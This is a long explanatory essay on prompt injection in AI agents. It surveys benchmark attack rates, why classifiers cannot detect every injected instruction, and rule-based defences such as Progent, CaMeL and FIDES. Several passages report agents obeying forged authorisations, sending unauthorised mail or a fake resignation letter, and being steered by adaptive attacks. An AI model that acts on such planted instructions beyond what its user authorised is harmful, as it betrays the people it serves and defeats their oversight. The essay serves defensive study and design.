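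Other features of the benchmark could distort the ranking. Models that contestants attacked in the competition tend to do worse because some of the attacks were designed for them. Anthropic therefore warned in July that the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable, and in September it left out models that recent competitions had targeted. The attacks are also fixed, so the ranking could change if attackers adapted to each model.

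Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker can try repeatedly. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded in 20.0% of cases. If every attempt had independently had a 3.1% chance of success, the second figure would have been 38%. Sol's weaknesses were therefore probably concentrated in certain scenarios, where repeated attempts often worked, while other scenarios resisted them. An average over all scenarios can hide a task for which the agent is unsafe.

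In September, the benchmark grew to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's score rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, though the model had not changed. Gray Swan now tested it with the fallback, but the new attacks more likely caused the rise, since the fallback made no visible difference in this benchmark. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that Opus 4.8 answered and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 answered. The fallback may have worsened results so much more in the Shade tests because Gray Swan had trained Shade on earlier Claude models.

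Fable 5.1 had the best score in September, with 1.0% after 15 attempts. Its remaining weakness was mostly in computer use, at 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. Anthropic describes all its models as substantially more robust than those of other developers. Most of the other developers' models scored between 24% and 53%, but Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 9.2%, not far from Fable 5's 6.5%.

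### What other developers deploy and disclose

Much of OpenAI's published work focuses on the model itself. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play and uses to find weaknesses before wider release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models did too well on the usual tests for the results to be informative. Anthropic gives the same reason for replacing older benchmarks.

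As public tests become too easy, each company relies more on private attackers, and their results are hard to compare. OpenAI reports 99.79% resistance for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic reports 0% attack success in the browser, but the relative strength of their attackers is unknown. Gray Swan's benchmark provides a rough check on OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's test and on 3.1% of single attempts in Gray Swan's. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that OpenAI's test was unusually easy. In Gray Swan's benchmark, the failure rate rises to 20% with 15 attempts, which a buyer could not learn from OpenAI's figure alone.

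VentureBeat compared what the three largest developers had disclosed about an earlier generation of models. Anthropic broke down its results for Claude Opus 4.6 by type of agent. OpenAI published benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, but did not break them down this way or show how the rates changed over repeated attempts. Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet and reported improvements relative to earlier models, but did not give absolute attack success rates for each type of agent. A large relative improvement can still leave a high rate, as when a 40% rate is halved to 20%.

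Google has been more open about the design of its guards. In June 2025, it described several layers around Gemini. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in mail and files, and extra text in the prompt reminds the model to keep to the user's task. Other software removes suspicious links and outside images from answers, and the assistant asks for confirmation before some risky actions. In December 2025, Google announced another layer for its Chrome agent, a second model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. Google keeps web page content from this model, which protects it from planted text but also hides details it might need to check.

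Microsoft described its layered guards in July 2025, a month after Aim published EchoLeak. Microsoft marks outside content so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, and a classifier called Prompt Shields looks for injections. Fixed rules block known ways of leaking data, such as images loaded from outside addresses, and some actions need the user's consent. EchoLeak had bypassed an earlier set of Microsoft's guards, so a list of layers is weak evidence of how well they work. To judge the current guards, a customer would need to know how many attacks get past each layer, and how many get past all of them, in tests where the attacker can practise against the guards.

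## Could a classifier ever recognise every injected instruction?

A classifier that reads only the text could not recognise every injected instruction, because the same words can be a legitimate request in one case and an attack in another. A guard that also receives the user's request, the source of the text and the proposed action can judge many of these cases correctly, but it will still fail when it lacks the fact that distinguishes a legitimate request from an attack. How much this matters depends on how often such cases arise and how much harm a mistake does.

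### One invoice, two senders

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to pay the invoices that arrived today. One is from a regular supplier and says that the supplier has changed banks and should be paid into a new account. The supplier may really have changed banks, or a fraudster who owns the new account may have broken into the supplier's mailbox and sent the invoice. The invoice would be identical in both cases, including the account number.

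If a genuine invoice and a fraudulent one have identical text, a text classifier must give them the same score. If it blocks them, it holds up a genuine payment, and if it allows them, the fraudster gets the money. More training data can't help, because the text contains no difference to learn.

A classifier also can't treat every instruction in outside text as an attack. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe. The instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but the user wants the agent to follow it.

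Existing classifiers also miss attacks that differ from ordinary text. *Confidently Wrong* tested three small detectors on a harmlessly worded instruction inside a document, where it was an injection. On a scale from 0 to 1, Protect AI's detector scored it 0.070, compared with 0.523 for the same instruction on its own. The two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 scored it 0.005 and 0.003 inside the document. Coherent text around the instruction lowered the score more than neutral padding of the same length did.

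### Contextual integrity

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) approaches the problem through contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on both the information and the norms of the setting. For example, an employee may send salary records to the company's payroll accountant but not to a stranger.

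Five parameters describe each flow of information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them to any action an agent might take.

| Parameter | Question about the agent's action | Answer for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The supplier, or someone using its mailbox |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of the new account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company's and the supplier's |
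| Information type | What data or action is involved? | A payment to an unfamiliar account |
| Transmission principle | What authorises the action? | The employee's request to pay today's invoices |

An attacker can supply a false value for any of these. The fraudster's invoice has a false sender, and a made-up approval from a manager would be a false transmission principle. An attacker can also argue that an action is in the user's interest, for instance by warning that an important client will leave unless the assistant confirms a meeting. If the warning is true, confirming the meeting may be right.

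Agents can get the norms wrong even without an attacker. In 100 test scenarios, a colleague's email contained one request the user had authorised and one they had not, which was to write to someone outside the company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorised request 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user stated that outside messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Some of these failures therefore came from vague instructions, which a user can easily correct.

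### What the experiments show

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested classifiers on 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the clause was a claim that the assistant already had permission to act, and in the other it was a neutral request or a statement that an automated reply would be fine. The first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.43 at telling the versions apart and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59, where random guessing would give 0.5.

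The task may still be possible. The clauses were different, so a classifier trained on similar pairs might well learn to separate them. Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to find explicit attempts to override instructions, which these emails did not contain. A more serious difficulty is that a claim of permission can be true, so even detecting every such claim would not establish which ones to block.

In another experiment, an automated attacker revised emails to make an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message without the user's permission. The revised emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals. The assistant often treated a forged authorisation as the user's own words. Without further changes, the best emails also worked in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

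The conditions favoured the attacker, who could read the assistant's system prompt. That prompt told the assistant to send mail without asking whenever this seemed appropriate, and no separate guard checked its actions. A program with access to the user's sent mail could have exposed some of the forgeries by searching for the messages the user had supposedly written. The experiment shows that an agent can be very bad at judging authority, but not that the evidence it needed was always unavailable.

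### The proof and its premises

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a short proof. Let *w*⁺ be a situation in which an action is appropriate, and *w*⁻ one in which an attacker has made the same action look appropriate. Let *O*(*w*) be everything the agent can observe in situation *w* when it decides, including the conversation, its memory, the tool results and the outcome of any checks. Suppose that *O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻). The agent must then act with the same probability *p* in both situations, so:

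P(acts in the attack) + P(blocks the appropriate action) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. For the invoice, a cautious agent could set *p* to 0 and never pay the fraudster, but it would also never pay a supplier who had really changed banks. Adding a guard with no further information does not change the result, because *p* can stand for the whole system's decision.

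The arithmetic is correct, but the proof assumes that two such situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they may not exist in every deployment, depending on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. They expect such cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy. This is a plausible forecast, but it is not part of the proof. The proof also takes the correct norm as given, although reasonable people may disagree about it.

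The proof also does not show how often the two situations occur. If only one invoice in 10,000 is ambiguous, an agent could in principle handle the other 9,999 correctly. The company can also resolve the ambiguity by phoning the supplier on a number it already has. A reliable answer distinguishes the two situations, so the proof no longer applies to them. But the call takes time and confirms only the bank account. An attacker may be able to invent a different claim that the company cannot check.

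### How much extra information helps

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a small classifier that takes the user's request into account. For each sentence in a tool result, it uses two lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent meaning. One represents the sentence alone. The other measures how much the sentence changes the meaning of the request and tool result taken together:

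φ(request + full text) − φ(request + text without the sentence)

Here φ is the program that turns text into an embedding. The classifier uses both lists to decide whether to delete the sentence. A sentence about a bank transfer might fit a request to pay a bill but stand out in a search for a hotel.

Liu and colleagues tested the classifier with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks than AgentDojo's. Removing the user's request from the classifier's input lowered the task completion rate without attacks from 36.7% to 28.3% and raised the success rate of fixed attacks from 3.5% to 7.9%. Removing the surrounding text instead lowered task completion to 16.7%. Context therefore helped the classifier both stop attacks and leave harmless sentences alone. Even with all the context, adaptive attacks succeeded in 8.6% of cases.

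*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard of the same name that also checks the proposed action and the evidence behind it. The guard records which texts led to the action and marks suspicious passages. It then checks whether the remaining passages justify the action and whether the action stays within the user's request. On 320 attacks in tasks that depended on outside information, it reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 87.5% of tasks.

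One of the paper's examples is a request to pay the latest electricity bill, into which an attacker has inserted a second payment. The genuine part of the bill does not justify that payment, so ARGUS has reason to block it. But if a fraudster has convincingly forged the entire bill, there may be no suspicious passage to find, and knowing that the payment details came from the bill does not help.

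A user can remove some of this uncertainty by saying which source to trust. For invoices, the company could name its own list of verified supplier accounts as the only authority. In a test case from *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a buyer presents evidence for a refund of $1,074.99, but the user has told the agent to rely on the shop's order record, which authorises $899.99, so the agent has a definite basis for rejecting the larger amount. The benchmark leaves out cases in which the request neither settles the decision nor names a record or procedure that does, so a good score would not show how a guard handles real ambiguity.

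### Why a fix like the one for SQL injection would not be enough

Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, as David C argued in a December 2025 post. The post's conclusion that prompt injection may well never have such a fix is a judgement about current models rather than a proof.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove a similar limit in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart from a model's internal representations is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap, which is the only case in which the error rate can be zero.

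A single word starts with the same representation whoever wrote it, so some overlap is certain at the model's input. Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap remains in later layers, where the model has combined each word with its context. But it could be very small. With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.999, the minimum error rate would be 0.05%. Their result doesn't cover systems in which a separate program authorises tool calls.

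Even a perfect boundary would not solve the invoice problem. The assistant could treat the whole invoice as data, follow only the employee's instruction to pay it, and still send the money to the fraudster. The account number is false data, which a parameterised query would not detect either. A boundary that stopped the agent from relying on outside text at all would prevent this payment, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that the agent would also have to ignore a genuine approval sent by email.

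### Other limits on guards

Some impossibility proofs apply to much less than their titles suggest. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a program that rewrites prompts cannot make every output safe if it leaves all safe prompts unchanged and makes similar changes to similar prompts. The proof is correct and computer-checked, but it does not cover classifiers that block text, output guards, combinations of guards or human review.

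*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, if a certain cryptographic puzzle is secure, someone could build a language model and disguise harmful prompts so that no filter much faster than the model could reliably detect them. This is a theoretical warning against protecting a large model with a very small classifier. A guard with as much computing power as the model could escape this limit, but the extra power would not reveal who owned the account on the invoice.

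### Impossibility, difficulty and acceptable risk

Two weeks after David C's post, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's automated attacker had found an email that made the company's browser agent send the user's boss a resignation letter instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent to resist the newly discovered attacks and expected to keep reducing the real-world risk. In March 2026, OpenAI added that input classifiers usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

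These statements are mostly about how difficult detection is. A guard may have all the evidence it needs and still make mistakes, which better training can reduce. Detection is impossible only when an attack cannot be told apart from a legitimate request using the available evidence. A developer may not know which kind of failure they face until someone builds a better guard. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

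The falling attack success rates in developers' tests suggest that agents could become safe enough for many uses without ever being perfect. Similarly, accountants can't tell from an invoice alone whether a supplier has changed banks, but companies accept some risk of fraud and keep paying invoices.

A rough estimate of the yearly loss is *N* × *s* × *L*, where *N* is the number of attacks a year, *s* the share that succeed and *L* the average loss from a success. Suppose 200 planted texts reach the office assistant each year and 0.1% succeed, or about one every five years. Few offices would worry if a success only spoiled a summary. But if each success costs €100,000, the expected loss is €20,000 a year, and a small company might not survive a year in which an attack succeeds.

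The estimate is only as accurate as the value used for *s*, which can rise sharply when an attacker adapts to the guard. An attacker will also prefer targets where *L* is large. David C advises organisations to distrust products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. An office might reasonably accept that risk for summarising mail but not for paying invoices into new accounts.

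## What can fixed rules stop that classifiers cannot?

Fixed rules can stop an agent from doing something it has no permission to do, however convincing the text that prompted it. Suppose the program that pays a company's invoices rejects any account that is not on the list of verified suppliers. A fraudster can't get past this rule by rewording an invoice, because the program compares only account numbers. The rule also delays some genuine payments when suppliers change banks, but the company accepts this because paying a fraudster would cost more.

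Fixed rules treat an injected action as an authorisation problem. Narisetty and colleagues connect them with the reference monitor, a 1972 idea for a component that must check every attempt to use a resource against a policy, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. In an agent, it is a program between the model and its tools. An action guard that uses a classifier sits in the same place, but its verdict depends on how a model interprets text, and an attacker can influence that interpretation.

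An agent with a valid login can still take an action that nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The company may allow payments of that size to that vendor, but nobody asked the agent to make a new commitment. The rules therefore have to reflect the task as well as the agent's general permissions. The systems Progent, CaMeL and FIDES attempt this.

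### Progent: limiting tools and their arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool, sometimes only with certain arguments, such as mail to one particular address. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and the program blocks any call that no rule allows. If the employee asks the office assistant for a summary of the morning's mail, Progent could work like this:

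1. Before the assistant reads any mail, a language model writes the initial rules from the employee's request. They allow the assistant to fetch today's messages and nothing else.
2. The assistant fetches the messages, including one from a stranger that asks for the salary file.
3. The language model may propose new rules based on what the mail tool returned. If the stranger's message has misled it, it may propose letting the assistant search the files and send mail.
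4. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the new rules with the old ones. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, Progent adopts a new policy *P*′ automatically only if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that *P*′ allows nothing new. Any other change needs approval.
5. The employee refuses the change. When the assistant tries to send the salary file, Progent blocks the call and tells the assistant to continue with the summary.

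This blocks every call outside the approved rules, provided that the employee's request is honest, the rules match that request and nobody approves a bad change. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text in a tool result may loosen the rules. The solver turns such a change into a visible request, so the risk is that someone approves it.

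Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it, even though the researchers automatically approved every request for more permissions to imitate a careless user. With only the initial rules, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules and every request to extend them, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed updates needed approval.

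On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, so the model that wrote the rules allowed them. Rules written by hand stopped these attacks too.

In published tests, how much Progent reduces task completion depends heavily on the tasks. Shi and colleagues found that Progent largely maintained the number of tasks completed. *DRIFT* (2025), which describes a rival system, reports that GPT-4o with Progent completed 76.3% of AgentDojo tasks without attacks and 61.2% under attack. But Progent can reduce completion far more on open-ended tasks, as the earlier results for GPT-4o-mini showed. A request to do whatever is on a to-do list does not reveal which tools the agent will need, so it is hard to write the right rules in advance.

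### An adaptive test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent would still work against an attacker who knew about it. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that also wrote the rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and repeated the test three times. The adaptive attack targeted the model that proposes new rules, the part of Progent that text can mislead. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

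| Setting | Fixed attack, no Progent | Fixed attack, Progent | Adaptive attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the fixed one on average. The researchers suspect that the changes meant to mislead the rule-writing model also made the text worse at steering the agent. The office results don't show whether Progent helps, because the small model ignored the planted text even without protection.

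Under attack, the agent completed 45.2% of tasks without Progent and about 26% with it. It also made about 15 times as many model calls per task with Progent. The drop in completed tasks is probably partly due to the small model, which had to write the rules as well as do the work.

The attacker in *AutoDojo* also failed to improve on a fixed attack against Progent, and Shi and colleagues' own adaptive attacks raised the success rate only slightly. These results are encouraging, but all of these attackers were less well equipped than the one that beat most of the classifiers in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Narisetty and colleagues tried one handwritten attack and did not test attacks that use only permitted tools. They also work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools based on this kind of rule.

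### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Willison explained how CaMeL repairs a flaw in this design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to pay today's invoices:

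1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that fetches the invoices, extracts the amount and account number from each, and pays them.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs this program, fetches the invoices. It tags each one with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads an invoice and returns the amount and account number in a fixed format. The interpreter tags both as coming from the invoice.
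4. Before making a payment, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policy. The policy could require either an account from the verified list or the employee's approval.

Text in an invoice can't make the assistant search for salary records, because the program contains no such step and the invoice can't add one. The text can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. The Dual LLM pattern had this flaw and would have sent the payment to that account. CaMeL tags the number as coming from the invoice, so the policy can block the payment.

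*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts the systems a program can reach. A sandbox that permits outgoing mail also permits a plausible-looking email containing private data, whereas CaMeL can block that email because of where its contents came from. CaMeL can also improve privacy because its quarantined model doesn't need to be as capable as the planner, so a company might run that model on its own computers and never send the contents of its mail to the planner's provider.

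These protections work only if the employee's request is trustworthy, the tags are accurate and someone has written suitable policies. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. None of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. The drop in task completion was much larger in the earlier comparison of defences, which used the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

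A fixed plan works badly when the agent has to read something to find out what to do next. *AgentDyn* (2026) points out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require this kind of replanning, so the benchmark makes systems that fix the plan in advance look better than they are. *DRIFT* reports that CaMeL completed none of six such tasks. On *AgentDyn*'s benchmark, CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. *AutoDojo* notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each part of that benchmark, so some of the failures may come from missing policies rather than the fixed plan.

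### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. When the assistant combines two documents, the result is untrusted if either document was, and only people who may read both may read the result:

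readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose the employee, the personnel director and the payroll accountant may read the salary file, and the employee, the personnel director and the sales team may read a budget report. If the assistant summarises both, only the employee and the personnel director may receive the summary.

FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. It can block an email unless every recipient is allowed to read the contents, and it can block a payment if untrusted text influenced the decision to pay. The recipient check stops the stranger's attempt to get the salary file even if the assistant treats the request as genuine. It could also stop the web-address leak that Greshake and colleagues described, if the developer treats each web request as a message to whoever runs the server.

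A strict reader check would also stop the employee from deliberately sending the file to a new accountant. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows data to be sent if every recipient may read it or if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. The agent can then send the file to the new accountant if the employee asks, but not if the stranger does.

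If the assistant read the morning's mail directly, it could no longer pay invoices. To avoid this, FIDES replaces untrusted text with a variable, a name such as "message 3" that the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. A separate model without tools can summarise the message or answer a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it contains a meeting request. A yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. The planner can also open the whole message, but then it can't take sensitive actions. FIDES can therefore adjust its plan to what it reads, which CaMeL can't do, but it may have fewer tools left to carry it out.

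Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its label checks, and none against FIDES with them. Adding label checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but reduced task completion much more than adding them to FIDES did. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks.

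| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks failed by design because they told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the checks treat as untrusted. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names. With o1, which is better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

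The zero is less impressive because the researchers marked as untrusted every kind of data field that an AgentDojo attack used. A company has to choose its labels without knowing where an attacker will write. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version of FIDES trusts any data that someone forgot to label. Microsoft (2026) offers FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework.

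*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is meant to work without rebuilding the agent. It reconstructs the flow of data from a record of an ordinary agent's steps, then checks that flow against security rules. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate to 3% and lowered task completion by only about 1%. But it has to infer which earlier text influenced each tool call, so it offers a weaker guarantee than a system that keeps untrusted text away from the planner.

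### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

A company can apply the same thinking without any of these systems by following least privilege, the principle Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 that each program should have only the permissions it needs for its work. An assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need a tool for paying invoices, and without that tool, no message can make it pay one. OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends short-lived credentials limited to the task, and suggests letting a coding agent propose a bug fix but not merge it.

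Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. Cline's issue-sorting agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but it could reach a cache that the publishing process used. OpenAI therefore advises companies to test tools in combination and review them again when an update adds new actions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test. Without human supervision, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

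- **A:** it processes untrusted input
- **B:** it can reach private data or sensitive systems
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world

The office assistant has all three properties. It could give up A by reading mail only from trusted senders, or B by working without access to private files or live systems. It could restrict C by sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person had checked the draft. An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could research on the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

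The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but covers more, because C includes making changes as well as sending data out, so the rule also applies to a fraudulent payment that leaks nothing. Meta presents it as a way to avoid the worst outcomes, not as complete protection. An agent with only A and C could still post spam, and one with only A and B could still give its user false information.

### Asking a person

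All of these approaches eventually need someone to approve exceptions. Approval works only if that person reads each request, and people who see too many requests may start approving all of them. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing message when he was tired from jet lag.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly people who use agents develop approval fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier studies of people becoming desensitised to security prompts, and Invariant's researchers suspected that many users of GitHub's connection chose "always allow". Neither group measured how often tired users approve an attack.

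Kolluri and colleagues measured how many approvals different designs need. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but also gives the planner information about the labels and rules, so it can look for a plan that needs fewer approvals. The table shows results for AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Design | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
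|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent, approval only when label checks fail | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, approval only when label checks fail | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Label checks stop attacks and also reduce how often an agent interrupts the user for approval. An agent with label checks may complete fewer tasks alone than an unprotected agent, but more than an agent that always asks for approval before consequential actions, as many products already do.

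Prudentia also lets the user approve a document instead of each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can mark the email as trusted once instead of approving ten actions separately. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job to the list, that approval covers it too. Prudentia's results are based on the assumption that a person would catch every harmful action, so they show how much work approval takes but not how reliable it is.

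An approval request is more useful if it gives the person the facts they need to decide. An employee who sees only "Allow payment?" has no reason to refuse. For the invoice, the request should show the amount, the account number, and that the number came from an email and is not on the verified list.

### Planning for an attack that succeeds

In its March 2026 guidance, OpenAI assumes that some attacks will fool the agent. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and will sometimes meet a persuasive liar. The employer trains the worker to be careful, but also limits how much they can refund, and the limit applies even when a customer's story convinces them.

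ChatGPT has a safeguard of this kind, called Safe Url, against leaks through web addresses. OpenAI designed it to detect when a request would send a third party something the assistant had learned in the conversation. If Safe Url detects this, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. It covers pages that the Atlas browser agent opens, and searches and page visits by Deep Research, the agent that ShadowLeak attacked. OpenAI says that the model refuses most of the attacks the company knows of, and Safe Url is meant for the ones it doesn't refuse.

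For the office assistant, this could mean a daily limit on its total payments. A limit of €2,000 would not stop a fraudulent invoice for €1,900, but it would cap the loss from a successful attack. The limit reduces *L*, the average loss, in the estimate *N* × *s* × *L*, even if nobody knows *s*, the share of attacks that succeed. The program that makes the payments should enforce the limit, since the assistant could misapply a limit that exists only in its instructions.

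### What the rules leave open

An attacker can still do harm through actions that the rules allow. If a listed supplier sends an inflated invoice, the assistant may pay the full amount into the supplier's verified account. The hotel listing mentioned earlier, which persuades an agent to recommend that hotel, also breaks no rule. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop such attacks, and they removed two of them from their AgentDojo tests.

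Fixed rules can also miss false content in an answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the separate model return an empty summary. The assistant then sends the summary to the right person, as the user asked, and breaks no rule. A summary falsely stating that the director has approved an invoice could also lead an employee to order an unauthorised payment. The labels would not block the payment because the order would come from a trusted user.

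Data can also leak without appearing in any message. Suppose the agent visits one page of a website if a salary is above €50,000 and another if not. Whoever runs the site learns something about the salary, although neither address contains it. FIDES does not prevent this kind of leak, because a rule strict enough to stop it would forbid almost every outside action once the agent had read private data. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two related leaks in their own system.

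Finally, a policy may be wrong. Someone may give a tool too many permissions, leave a supplier's old account on the verified list or paste a stranger's text into a request that the system treats as trusted. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and still finds such policies difficult, so he is nervous about asking ordinary users to write them. A badly written rule also fails in the same way every time, so an attacker who finds the mistake can keep using it.

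### What classifiers still add

Classifiers can cover some of these gaps because they assess what a text means. A payment rule does not stop planted text from distorting a summary, but an input guard might remove that text before the assistant reads it. An output guard might flag an email that the rules would allow because its recipient is permitted, but that contains far more personal information than the task requires. Both guards will still miss some cases.

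An input classifier can also remove crude attacks before they reach the person who approves exceptions, who may then review the remaining requests more carefully. A classifier with many false alarms would have the opposite effect if each alarm produced another request to review.

OpenAI's enterprise guide suggests using a review model to flag ambiguous cases and recommend human review, while fixed policies enforce payment limits and block unapproved destinations. It advises that the model's review "should never be the only protection" against effects that must not happen automatically. Developers can follow this advice by letting the classifier block a call or refer it to a person, but never approve one that the rules forbid. If the classifier then misses a fraudulent invoice, the payment program still blocks the transfer to an unknown account.
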